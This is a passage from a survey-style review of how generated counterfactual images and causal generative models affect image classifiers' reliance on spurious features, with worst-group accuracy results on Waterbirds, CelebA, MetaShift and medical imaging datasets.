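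The paper reports what happens to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without each part:

| Version | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5% |
| No contrastive pretraining | 89.6% |
| No warm-up before GroupDRO | 87.7% |
| Same learning rate for all layers | 85.8% |
| Ordinary training on real images | 70.8% |

Removing the contrastive stage lowers performance by 2.9 points, the smallest of the three drops. Without this stage, the network still trains on the generated images with GroupDRO and gains 19 of the 22 points that the full method gains over ordinary training. This is plausible because the two land prompts alone add more than 2,000 images of waterbirds on land. The pairs therefore seem to help, but much less than the generated images and GroupDRO. The paper gives no standard deviations for the reduced versions.

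### Pairs whose label changes

An edit can also change the class and keep the background, as when DDB replaces a warbler with a waterbird in the same forest. The two predictions should then differ, and the classifier should rely on what changed between the images.

Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, turn this into a loss. For images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with different labels, the direction from one to the other is $\hat g_i=x_j-x_i$. The gradient $g_i=\nabla_xf(x_i)$ is the direction in which the classifier's score for the new class rises fastest. The loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

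$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}}=1-\frac{g_i\cdot\hat g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert\hat g_i\rVert}$$

The reasoning comes from a first-order approximation, $f(x_j)\approx f(x_i)+g_i\cdot(x_j-x_i)$. For a gradient of a given length, the score changes most between the two images when the gradient points from one to the other. The approximation is good only if the images are close together, so the method works best with small edits.

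Suppose two numbers describe an image, one for the bird and one for the background, and an edit changes only the bird, so $\hat g=(2,0)$. A classifier that uses both equally has a gradient of $(1,1)$ and a loss of 0.29. One that uses only the bird has a gradient of $(1,0)$ and a loss of 0. The loss therefore penalizes reliance on features the edit didn't change.

The image experiment used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of objects. A GAN removed some objects from the photographs, such as the person on a surfboard, and the classifier had to list the objects that remained. The scores are mean average precision, and the last column covers combinations of objects that never occur in training.

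| Training | Original photographs | Edited photographs | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 71.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Original and edited | 72.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| With gradient supervision | 72.9 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| With gradient supervision on random pairs | 71.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |

Random pairs gave no improvement, so the benefit comes from matching each photograph with its own edit. On edited photographs, the extra images added 5.9 points, and gradient supervision added a modest 1.2 more. The table doesn't include variation between runs.

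Label-changing pairs can also mislead a classifier. If an edit changes only some of the features that define a class, the unchanged ones appear with both labels and look spurious. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) proves this for a linear model. When the edited features carry too small a share of the class signal, the model can end up further from the ideal classifier than one trained without edits. The paper reports the same problem in text, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on edits that insert words reached 79.3% on new edits of that kind, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary examples. On edits that replace words, it reached only 67.8%, compared with 75.2% for the model trained on ordinary examples.

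DDB's edits could cause this problem because the new bird must fit inside the old one's outline. Similar outlines then appear with both labels, even though a heron's long neck is a good reason to call it a waterbird. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) uses both kinds of edit. Given a box around the object, the method alters the inside to remove the class and the outside to vary the context. This improved accuracy over earlier methods when the spurious correlation no longer held.

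### When a pair is unfaithful

A same-label pair is unfaithful if the edit also changes something that defines the class. Suppose a linear classifier scores a bird as $\theta_b b+\theta_g g$, where $b$ is 1 if a gull's bill is visible and 0 if not, and $g$ is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. A faithful edit that moves the gull to land changes only $g$. The two images' features $(b,g)$ then differ by $(0,2)$, so equal scores require $\theta_g=0$, as intended.

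Now suppose another edit also paints over the bill. The difference is $(1,2)$, and equal scores require

$$\theta_b+2\theta_g=0$$

Together with $\theta_g=0$ from the faithful pair, this gives $\theta_b=0$, so the classifier must ignore the bill as well as the background. With only the unfaithful pair, $\theta_g=-\theta_b/2$, so land counts as evidence for a waterbird, which offsets the missing bill.

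If the classifier must give both images in every pair exactly the same prediction, one unfaithful pair can make it discard a real feature, however many faithful pairs there are. Bai and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition to find the $r$ directions that account for most of the differences within pairs, and remove only those. With ten faithful pairs, one unfaithful pair and $r=1$, the classifier still uses the bill and gives the background only about 5% as much weight. A small $r$ can leave some spurious features in place, but a large one also removes real features.

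Bai and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with a linear classifier on CLIP features. Worst-group accuracy was 78.1% without pairs and 81.2% with pairs built to be counterfactuals. It fell to 52.1% when each image was paired with its nearest neighbor instead, and to 26.9% with random pairs. Bad pairs thus lowered accuracy far more than good pairs raised it, at least for a classifier that already had strong features.

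Removing only the main directions doesn't protect against an error that occurs in every pair. If every edit hid the bill, the main direction would be $(1,2)$. Someone has to check what the edits changed, as the teacher does in CFKD. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the teacher's check but uses a faster generator.

Comparing edited versions with each other avoids some of these errors. If the same tight mask trims the bill from all four versions of a gull, the versions don't differ in the bill, so the contrastive loss doesn't penalize the network for using bills. But that gull's bill is then missing from the pretraining images, and the network has to learn about it later from the original photographs.

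## Causal generative models for medical images

Replacing the lake behind a gull with a forest doesn't change the bird. Medical images are harder to edit because their attributes affect one another. Older patients have more heart disease, for example, and very sick patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine. The prompt "the same chest at age 80" doesn't specify whether disease should appear along with the signs of age. A generator that has learned only which attributes tend to occur together may add disease, a drainage tube and the look of a different machine. Causal generative models have explicit rules for what a change should affect and what should stay the same.

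### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from its direct causes and a noise variable of its own:

$$x_k := f_k(pa_k,\ \epsilon_k)$$

Here $pa_k$ stands for the direct causes of $x_k$, and $\epsilon_k$ for everything else that affects it. The noise variables are independent of one another, and no variable can cause itself, even indirectly. A small model for chest X-rays might contain age $a$, scanner $c$, disease $d$ and the image $x$:

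$$a:=\epsilon_a,\qquad c:=\epsilon_c,\qquad d:=f_d(a,\epsilon_d),\qquad x:=f_x(a,c,d,\epsilon_x)$$

The rules work in one direction, so setting the age to 80 can change the disease, but setting the disease can't change the age. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. A counterfactual also keeps one patient's noise values, so the result is an X-ray of the same person.

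Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, used neural networks for the rules. They first tested this on handwritten digits that they had altered so that thicker strokes were brighter. Because they knew the true rules, they could compute the correct counterfactual and compare it with the model's output. When they made the strokes thicker, the full causal model had an average pixel error of 17.6. A second model lacked the link from thickness to brightness, so it thickened the digit without brightening it, and its error was 31.8. A third model, whose images depended on neither property, had an error of 41.6. Checking only the digit's thickness would have missed the second model's mistake.

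### Changing the scanner of one chest X-ray

Suppose a hospital has an X-ray from scanner A and wants to know how the same chest would have looked on scanner B. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Abduction** infers the noise behind this particular image. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a code $z$, which should capture the patient's anatomy and posture. A decoder then uses the code and the known attributes to predict a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every pixel. The remaining detail is $u=(x-\mu)/\sigma$. If a pixel has a brightness of 140 and the decoder predicts $\mu=132$ and $\sigma=4$, then $u=2$. Together, $z$ and $u$ make up the image's noise $\epsilon_x$.
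2. **Action** replaces the scanner's rule with $c:=\text{B}$. Age and disease keep their values because neither depends on the scanner.
3. **Prediction** runs the decoder again with the new scanner and the same $z$ and $u$. If it now predicts $\mu=120$ and $\sigma=4$ for that pixel, the new brightness is $120+4\times2=128$.

When the spread is constant, as in the experiments of Pawlowski and colleagues, the calculation simplifies to

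$$\tilde x = x+\mu(z,\tilde c)-\mu(z,c)$$

where the tilde marks the changed values. The model adds the predicted effect of the new scanner to the original X-ray, so fine details that the decoder can't reproduce remain in the image. A typical conditional generator would return only the decoder's new prediction, which is often blurry.

When we change the age, the model has to recompute the disease from the new age and the patient's own $\epsilon_d$, so the training label may change too. To get an older patient with the same diagnosis, we would have to fix both age and disease.

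The distinction between direct and indirect changes also matters in the brain scans that Pawlowski and colleagues modeled. Raising a person's age in the model slightly enlarged the brain's fluid-filled ventricles and reduced total brain volume. Changing brain volume directly had the opposite effect on the ventricles, so requesting an older brain produces a different image from requesting a smaller one.

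### Hierarchical models and ignored requests

The first models of this kind worked only at low resolution. In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) replaced the single code with a hierarchy of codes and produced chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels. Their causal graph contains age, sex, race and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with age as a cause of effusion. On a digit test like the earlier one, the brightness error after changing the digit was 1.9 levels, compared with 10.4 for the older model.

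They also found that the decoder can fail to make a requested change. If the code already contains signs of effusion, for instance, the decoder may reproduce them even when the request is for healthy lungs. To prevent this, they train classifiers to recognize each attribute. They then freeze the classifiers and fine-tune the generator until the classifiers detect the requested values in its counterfactuals, while requiring that it fit the original images no worse than before.

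The table shows how well the classifiers' predictions matched the requested values. For sex, race and effusion, it gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Attribute changed | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.2% | 100.0% |
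| Race | 58.4% | 86.7% |
| Effusion | 72.4% | 98.2% |
| Age (average error) | 10.1 years | 6.6 years |

Before fine-tuning, changing a patient's recorded race had almost no detectable effect on the image. The results after fine-tuning are probably too favorable, because the attribute classifiers provide both the training signal and the final score. A generator can learn to raise a particular classifier's score without making a change that a radiologist would recognize.

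### Assumptions the data cannot check

The counterfactuals depend on the causal graph being right, and a collection of X-rays can't confirm that it is. A model in which age causes disease can fit the same records as well as one in which disease causes age. Medical knowledge rules out the second model, but the causal direction between disease and body weight is less obvious.

The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences two of the variables. Suppose emergency patients usually go to scanner A and outpatients to scanner B. If the model leaves out this difference, it may treat the higher rate of disease in scanner A's images as an effect of the machine. It could then remove fluid from the lungs when it converts an image from scanner A to scanner B, and add fluid in the reverse direction. CycleGAN similarly removed and added tumors when the two collections of brain scans differed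 in how many patients were sick.

Even the correct causal graph and unlimited data may not determine what would happen to an individual. Suppose half of the images from each scanner show a faint nodule. Under one possible rule, changing the scanner preserves every diagnosis, so the same patients would show a nodule on both scanners. Under another, it reverses every diagnosis, so patients who show a nodule on scanner A would show none on scanner B, and vice versa. Both rules predict nodules in 50% of the images from each scanner, so even randomly assigning patients to scanners would not reveal which rule is correct.

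The second rule is medically absurd, but it could pass tests of composition, reversibility and effectiveness. Requesting the original scanner changes nothing, switching to the other scanner and back restores the nodule, and after each switch the image looks like it came from the requested scanner. Scans of the same patients on both machines would expose the error. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest a similar check for age, using a second brain scan taken a few years later as an approximate counterfactual.

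### Training on the same patient from two scanners

Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, used a hierarchical model to make a classifier less sensitive to the scanner. Their graph for mammograms contains only the scanner and the image, and their graph for chest X-rays also includes sex. They reason that the noise will capture everything else about the patient. This holds only if the omitted factors are unrelated to the scanner, and the emergency patients in the example above would violate that assumption. The benefit of omitting these factors is that the generator needs no disease labels.

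The team paired each real image with a synthetic version of it as if taken on a randomly chosen scanner, and trained a network to produce similar features for the two. The loss has the same form as the contrastive loss used to compare images of birds on different backgrounds. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on labeled real images to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays or predict breast density in mammograms.

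The pretraining data consisted of 64,989 chest X-rays from two scanners and 223,086 mammograms from five. One scanner model produced about 90% of the mammograms. The table gives the gain in AUC over ordinary contrastive training when few labels were available.

| Scanner | Task | Labeled images | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Pneumonia | 3,249 | 2.5 points |
| Philips | Pneumonia | 3,249 | 0.6 points |
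| Clearview CSM | Breast density | 2,230 | 3.0 points |
| Senographe Pristina | Breast density | 2,230 | 1.3 points |
| Lorad Selenia | Breast density | 2,230 | 0.7 points |

The gains were largest for scanners with few training images. They also extended to mammograms from Vietnam, which had not been used in pretraining or to train the generator. AUC on those mammograms rose by 4 to 6 points with 560 to 1,121 labels. The advantage shrank as the number of labels grew, and often disappeared when the team fine-tuned the whole network with all the labels.

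Roschewitz and colleagues also trained a network on the same real and generated images without pairing them. This network improved results on some scanners but not others, so pairing accounts for part of the benefit. A classifier could identify the mammogram scanner from the network's features with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 87% after training on the unpaired images and 68% after training on pairs. Chance accuracy is at most 20%, so the features learned from pairs still revealed much about the scanner. Comparing real images with generated ones may also discourage the network from using traces left by the generator, as with CAMEL's translation-consistency loss.

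The generator didn't need to be very accurate. A version trained for only one pass through the data produced the look of the requested scanner in 49% of cases, yet training with its images matched or beat training without counterfactuals. The main version succeeded in 77% of cases, and fine-tuning it with a scanner classifier raised this to 96%. However, Roschewitz and colleagues cite evidence that such fine-tuning can exaggerate attributes other than the one being changed.

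The better generator improved AUC on the Pristina scanner by 0.5 to 4 points, depending on the number of labels. But the test set contains only 101 Pristina images. An accuracy of 80% measured on 101 images has a standard error of 4 points, and the paper's error bars cover only differences between three training runs. The effect on this scanner is therefore uncertain, and some other scanners showed no clear improvement.

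Pairs of male and female versions of the same chest also helped. With the fewest labels, AUC for pneumonia in women rose by 2 points on the Spanish images used for pretraining and by 5 on CheXpert, an American dataset. On a third dataset the gap between the sexes also narrowed, but partly because results for men got slightly worse.

Pairing makes it more harmful for the generator to erase signs of disease. If the generator removes a small patch of pneumonia when it edits an image to look like it came from another scanner, the network may learn to ignore such patches. A radiologist or a separate disease classifier could check for this by comparing the two versions.

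### Diffusion models without a causal graph

The broadest medical study, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024), uses conditional generation with no causal graph. Its diffusion models generate new images from a diagnosis, sometimes together with a hospital or a demographic attribute. The images don't show what a particular patient would have looked like if these had been different. Where the model accepts an attribute, the method samples each of its values equally often but keeps each disease as common as it was in the real data. A classifier then trains on real and generated images together.

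In histology, the task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The labeled dataset contained 455,954 image patches from five hospitals, two of which the researchers kept out of training. The diffusion model could also learn from 1.8 million unlabeled patches from the other three. On a hospital left out of training, combining generated images with random color changes raised accuracy by 48.5% relative to training without augmentation, but by only 3.2% relative to training with color changes alone. The color changes therefore account for most of the gain, which is plausible because hospitals stain tissue differently. The generated images helped more when two of the three training hospitals had only 100 labeled patches each.

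For chest X-rays, Ktena and colleagues trained on 201,055 images from CheXpert and tested on 17,723 from another American collection. Adding generated images raised average AUC for five conditions by 5.2% in relative terms and shrank the gap between men and women by 44.6%. The diffusion model received only the diagnosis, so the gap didn't shrink because men and women were deliberately balanced. One possible reason is that the generated images weakened links between diseases. In CheXpert, effusion accompanies about half the cases of several other conditions, but most conditions overlap much less in the test collection.

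The most striking results came from dermatology, where the classifier had to distinguish 27 skin conditions, three of which the researchers counted as high-risk. They removed photographs until one sex had at most 100 in the training set. Adding images generated from both diagnosis and sex improved sensitivity, the share of high-risk cases that the classifier recognized, by 27.3% on similar patients and 63.5% on patients from Australia. The gap between the sexes on the Australian images became 7.5 times smaller.

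The comparison favors the generator because the diffusion model had trained on unlabeled images from the Australian dataset and the baseline classifier had not. Some of the improvement may come from those extra images rather than from balancing the sexes. The two versions of the study are also inconsistent. In the preprint, which has the same title, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) count four high-risk conditions, including urticaria, but report the same percentages.

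In the preprint, three dermatologists also each examined 488 generated photographs covering eight conditions and judged only half good enough to diagnose. For the diagnosable images, their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of real photographs. The diagnosable images were therefore about as recognizable as real ones, but many others were labeled with a condition that no expert could confirm. The training data contained fewer than 50 photographs of melanoma, and experts were highly confident about only five of them.

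### An AUC below 50%

Luo and colleagues tested SAGE on skin lesion images from the ISIC collection, where hair and gel bubbles can act as misleading cues. They used the data splits from an earlier method, DISC, and took the results for the other methods from the DISC paper.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 36.4% (0.9) |
| ERM with ordinary augmentation | 38.9% (1.5) |
| DISC | 55.1% (2.3) |
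| SAGE | 57.8% (3.3) |

SAGE beats GroupDRO by 21 points, but its AUC is still close to chance. Given one lesion from each class, the classifier would rank them correctly about 58% of the time. The 2.7-point lead over DISC is smaller than the standard deviation of SAGE's result.

An AUC well below 50% means a classifier consistently ranks the classes in the wrong order. Reversing GroupDRO's scores would give an AUC of 63.6%, higher than SAGE's, but knowing to reverse them would require labeled images from the test population. Luo and colleagues don't explain the low scores. A likely cause is that a cue such as hair accompanied one class in training and the other in the test images. SAGE seems to have weakened the misleading cue without learning much about the lesions. CAMEL's AUC of 92.5% on ISIC images isn't comparable because it came from a different split.

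### Removing the tube along with the disease

Recent methods edit chest X-rays using written instructions. *PRISM* (2025), which builds on Stable Diffusion, can remove medical devices such as tubes from an X-ray. A classifier trained on the original dataset still detected devices after their removal, probably because devices often appear with pleural effusion. After retraining with edited images, the classifier no longer detected the removed devices.

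This could mean that the retrained classifier had learned to recognize the devices themselves. But if most of the edited training images lacked devices, it could also have learned that traces of the generator mean "no device". Testing it on real X-rays that show effusion without a tube would distinguish between the two explanations.

The opposite edit, removing the disease, can produce an image that is causally correct but adds little to the training data. Doctors insert a chest drain because a patient has fluid around the lungs. Without the fluid there would have been no drain, so a correct counterfactual removes both. But the result is a healthy chest without a drain, which is already common in the training set. Removing the correlation between drain and disease requires images of healthy lungs with a drain and diseased lungs without one. The editor therefore has to set both variables,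 for example disease to "absent" and drain to "present", even if few patients look like that.

Edits can also change who the patient appears to be. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) describes methods that alter demographic attributes when only the disease should change. Its own method, InstructX2X, restricts each edit to a specific region and produces a map of where the change should occur. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) also aims to keep edits local. Local edits should leave the rest of the body unchanged, but a chest drain often lies in the same region as the fluid, so a local edit could still remove it.

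### Too few patients to test on

Generated images can add training examples for a rare group, but we still need real patients to find out whether the classifier works for that group. If a test set contains 20 older women with a certain disease, one changed prediction moves the measured sensitivity by 5 points. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 patients with the disease from that group. A hospital that needs a generator because it has only 50 such patients can't run this test by itself.

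Testing a classifier on generated images may not reveal errors it learned from the generator. If the generator renders a disease incorrectly in older women, a classifier trained on its images may score well on test images with the same mistake. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator can produce incorrect images for a particular combination of diagnosis and attribute, and that the classifier may then make confident errors on real patients with that combination.

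Test patients also have to come from more than one place. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that disease classifiers use demographic attributes as shortcuts. Removing those shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training set while maintaining overall performance, but this improvement did not carry over to data from other sources. A smaller gap at the hospital that supplied the training images is therefore weak evidence that the gap will be small elsewhere.

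## Worst-group accuracy compared with reweighting and robust training

On the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, the best methods that generate images do about as well as the best methods that don't. The table below lists the main worst-group accuracies. Most of the rows without generated images come from Kirichenko and colleagues. The ERM row comes from Luo and colleagues, who also list the MetaShift results for JTT and DFR. GroupDRO's MetaShift result comes from *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, whose own method appears in the table as cross-variant learning. SUBG is ordinary training on a random subset of the data, with every group cut to the size of the smallest.

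| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No generated images** | | | | |
| ERM | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| JTT | Validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 64.6% |
| SUBG | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | n/a |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 67.1% |
| DFR | Validation, for tuning and training | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
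| **Generated images** | | | | |
| ASPIRE with ERM | Group sizes only | 78.7% | 50.5% | n/a |
| ASPIRE with GroupDRO | Training and validation | 92.8% | 90.1% | n/a |
| Clustered DreamBooth | Training | 88.1% | 84.1% | n/a |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| DDB | Validation, for tuning | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| Cross-variant learning | Training and validation | 92.5% | n/a | 81.7% |

DDB leads DFR on Waterbirds by 0.1 points, a difference of less than one image out of the test set's 642 waterbirds on land. On CelebA, DFR and GroupDRO beat DDB, SAGE and Clustered DreamBooth by 2.5 to 4.8 points, or about five to nine of the 180 test images of blond men. Only ASPIRE combined with GroupDRO scores higher on CelebA.

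SUBG deletes images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet worst-group accuracy comes within about a point of SAGE and Clustered DreamBooth. On CelebA it leaves 5,548 of 162,770 images and matches SAGE and DDB. Someone with group labels for the training set can therefore get most of the benefit of these generators by deleting images.

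On MetaShift, by contrast, all three generative methods tested beat DFR by 6 to 9 points, even though DFR refits its last layer on real validation images with shelves like those in the test set. One reason may be that the validation set has only 34 cats and 47 dogs, so a balanced subset contains at most 68 images.

A generator may not be necessary for this gain either. Decompose-and-Compose (DaC) uses an ERM network's attribution scores to separate the object from the rest of the image, then combines parts of images from different classes. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.3% on MetaShift and 92.3% on Waterbirds, using group labels only for tuning. The generative methods lead it by 0.8 to 3.4 points on MetaShift, where an accuracy of 80% measured on 201 cats has a standard error of 2.8 points. DaC does less well on CelebA, at 81.9%, where hair color and gender are harder to separate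 than a bird and its background.

### Adding generated images to robust training

Generated images and robust training can also be combined. Ghosh and colleagues added ASPIRE's images to the training data for nine methods, and worst-group accuracy rose for all nine on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Four of the methods are shown here.

| Training method | Waterbirds, alone → with ASPIRE | CelebA, alone → with ASPIRE |
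|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4% → 78.7% | 43.4% → 50.5% |
| DFR | 81.7% → 85.3% | 80.5% → 85.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% → 90.2% | 81.1% → 85.7% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% → 92.8% | 88.9% → 90.1% |

GroupDRO, the strongest method, gained the least from the synthetic images. It correctly classified about nine more images of waterbirds on land and two more of blond men, so neither gain is convincing alone. The consistent improvement across nine methods is better evidence, although they all used images from the same generator and the same test sets.

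The same experiment also tested images from an earlier method that imitates the training set without trying to remove the spurious attribute. For all nine methods on both datasets, these images lowered worst-group accuracy, by 0.8 to 7.2 points, and raised average accuracy. Adding more images like those in the training set thus made the classifiers better on typical images but worse on rare ones, a loss that average accuracy alone would not show.

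### Without group labels

SAGE's advantage is clearest when the groups are unlabeled. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, it beats the best other label-free method by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift. On CelebA, that method is MaskTune, which masks the image regions that an ERM network relies on most and then fine-tunes the network on the masked images. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, it is DISC, which uses a bank of named concepts to look for spurious attributes and mixes images to balance them.

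SAGE's lead amounts to about five birds on Waterbirds and about 14 of the 180 blond men on CelebA. The CelebA lead is harder to attribute to chance, but DISC has no CelebA result in this comparison and might have come closer than MaskTune. ASPIRE with ERM is the nearest generative competitor, since it needs only the group sizes, and SAGE beats it by 11 points on Waterbirds and 35 on CelebA.

Group labels still help on Waterbirds and CelebA, where SAGE scores 3.4 and 2.6 points below DFR, respectively. These gaps are small enough to accept when the spurious attribute is unknown, especially since JTT's accuracy on CelebA halves without validation labels. When the attribute is known, labeling a validation set and using DFR is the simpler choice.

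### When 99.9% of the images follow the correlation

Reweighting relies on rare images, so it should fail when almost none are left, as in the 99.9% test by Basu and colleagues. At that ratio, Waterbirds would have about five minority images alongside its 4,555 majority images. On CelebA, the minority groups in this test include non-blond women, who make up 44% of the usual training set, so gender becomes a misleading cue for both hair colors.

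The table gives worst-group accuracy. SELF is a relative of DFR that retrains the last layer with fewer group labels.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.0% | 31.7% | 31.0% |
| GroupDRO | 23.5% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| SELF | 25.5% | 45.6% | 0.6% |
| FFR | 57.3% | 22.8% | 55.0% |
| Plain prompts | 69.9% | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 84.2% | 81.8% | 60.5% |

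Clustered DreamBooth beats GroupDRO by 61 points on Waterbirds, 55 on CelebA and 30 on UTKFace. These differences are too large to plausibly be noise. GroupDRO does slightly worse than ERM on all three datasets, perhaps because it heavily weights a few images that the network can memorize.

FFR's 22.8% on CelebA shows that balanced synthetic images are not enough if later training reintroduces the bias. In the extended version of the paper by Basu and colleagues, FFR's network scores 48.9% after training on synthetic images alone. Fine-tuning the whole network on the biased real images then appears to have lowered its accuracy by about 26 points. The network trained on images from plain prompts started at 78.3% and lost only about a point, because only its last layer was refitted.

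This experiment is the strongest evidence for generating images, but it doesn't test DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ERM can learn to recognize the birds even without minority images, so retraining the last layer on a balanced set of real validation images might have improved the ERM network's worst-group accuracy here too. DFR wouldn't help if the validation set were as biased as the training set, which is likely when both come from the same source.

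GroupDRO also had less data. All the classifiers started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but Clustered DreamBooth had additional outside data from Stable Diffusion and CLIP. The result therefore shows that a pretrained generator can effectively add outside knowledge of blond men and of waterbirds on land, but not that generating images makes better use of the biased dataset than reweighting does.

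Simpler ways of making images can also work under these conditions, as AutoBackSwap did on Waterbirds. On Hard ImageNet, which has no minority training images, ASPIRE raised ERM from 12.6% to 50.1%, but Ghosh and colleagues report 65.6% for GroupDRO without any generated images. This result is surprising because GroupDRO had no minority images to upweight, and it is a reason not to treat the method's collapse in the 99.9% test as a general rule.

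### Comparing numbers from different papers

Results for ordinary training on Waterbirds range from 63.7% to 74.9% across the papers, even though they all use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and nominally the same benchmarks.

| Source | Method | ERM | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Clustered DreamBooth | 63.7% | 88.1% | 24.4 |
| *Breaking Spurious Correlations* | Cross-variant learning | 70.8% | 92.5% | 21.7 |
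| *DDB* | DDB | 74.6% | 93.0% | 18.4 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | DFR | 74.9% | 92.9% | 18.0 |
| Luo and colleagues | SAGE | 73.2% | 89.5% | 16.3 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | ASPIRE with ERM | 74.4% | 78.7% | 4.3 |

Clustered DreamBooth has the largest gain but the second-lowest final accuracy. Neither ranking is fair, because a weak baseline leaves more room for improvement and better training settings tend to raise final accuracy. Most of the ERM results are within the variation between Luo and colleagues' own runs, which had a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The 63.7% result is low even allowing for that variation, and Basu and colleagues say they did not tune their training settings.

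Reported results for the same method differ between papers by as much as results for different methods. *Breaking Spurious Correlations* lists DDB at 88.4% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift, while *DDB* itself reports 93.0% and 81.2%. With the lower figures, DDB would fall behind DFR on Waterbirds and be level with DaC on MetaShift. The standard deviations in *DDB* are 0.1 and 0.2 points, compared with 1.8 and 2.2 in the later paper, but they leave out variation between sets of edited images.

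DFR's results vary even more. Ghosh and colleagues report 81.7% for it on Waterbirds, 11 points below the result of Kirichenko and colleagues. Combining DFR with ASPIRE raises Ghosh and colleagues' figure to 85.3%, still well below the result Kirichenko and colleagues got without generated images.

The datasets also differ slightly. The training sets in *Breaking Spurious Correlations* contain 4,756 Waterbirds images, 39 fewer than usual, and 1,123 MetaShift images, 99 more than Luo and colleagues use. The extra images make up about a tenth of the MetaShift training set, which is enough to matter when the leading methods are two or three percentage points apart.

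Many of the baseline results are copied from earlier papers. Luo and colleagues take their Waterbirds and CelebA baselines from the original papers and their MetaShift baselines from the DaC paper, and *DDB* does the same. Basu and colleagues mark GroupDRO as their own run of existing code, but its worst-group and average accuracies on the original Waterbirds and CelebA match those listed by Kirichenko and colleagues to the decimal, which suggests that these four numbers are also copied. The results at 99.9% must be new, so a change in training settings could explain part of GroupDRO's drop between the two versions, though it could hardly explain a drop of more than 60 points.

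The methods also use group-labeled validation images differently. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has these images should use them to build a better model, not just to tune one. On that view, DFR is the right baseline for DDB because both need the same labels.

Most of the generative results are averages of only three runs. Their standard deviations measure how much accuracy varies when the model is retrained and evaluated on the same test images, but not how much it would vary with different test images. For an accuracy of 86% on the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about 2.6 points. SAGE reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points for this group, which makes its result look much more precise than it is.

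### Better features or a better last layer

DFR's success raises the question of whether generated training images improve a network's features at all. Luo and colleagues tested this by applying the same DFR step to networks trained with and without SAGE's images. The gains from SAGE's images were 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 18.5 on CelebA and 7.9 on MetaShift.

The CelebA gain is probably inflated, because simplified DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of only 62.8% there with the original network. If the feature test used simplified DFR, the generated images raised that accuracy to about 81%, still 7 points below standard DFR with features learned from real images alone. A more believable estimate is the 6.2 points that better features added on CelebA when Luo and colleagues refitted the last layer on generated images instead.

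The MetaShift result holds up better. Adding 7.9 points to the 69.5% from simplified DFR gives about 77%, well above standard DFR's 72.8%. Refitting on generated images gives a similar gain of 5.7 points. MetaShift has only 1,024 training images, all showing animals in settings that are absent from the test set, so the earlier layers have more to learn from new images.

An ImageNet experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues shows more clearly where refitting the last layer falls short. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognize objects by texture. When shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, a standard ResNet-50 follows the shape only 21% of the time. Stylized ImageNet is a synthetic copy of the dataset with textures replaced by a style-transfer program. Refitting the last layer on these images raised the share to 34%, and training the whole network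 on them raised it to 81%. Full training on the synthetic images changed what the network learned in a way that reweighting could not. But the fully retrained network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos fell from 76% to 60%, partly because texture is often a useful clue.

### Real images as the alternative

Generated images should also be compared with real images of the same groups. This comparison is easy to approximate on Waterbirds because its images are composites, and more can be made. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced backgrounds in the training set until each kind of bird was equally common on land and water, which takes about 2,150 replacements. Ordinary training on the balanced set reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 73.8% for training on the original set.

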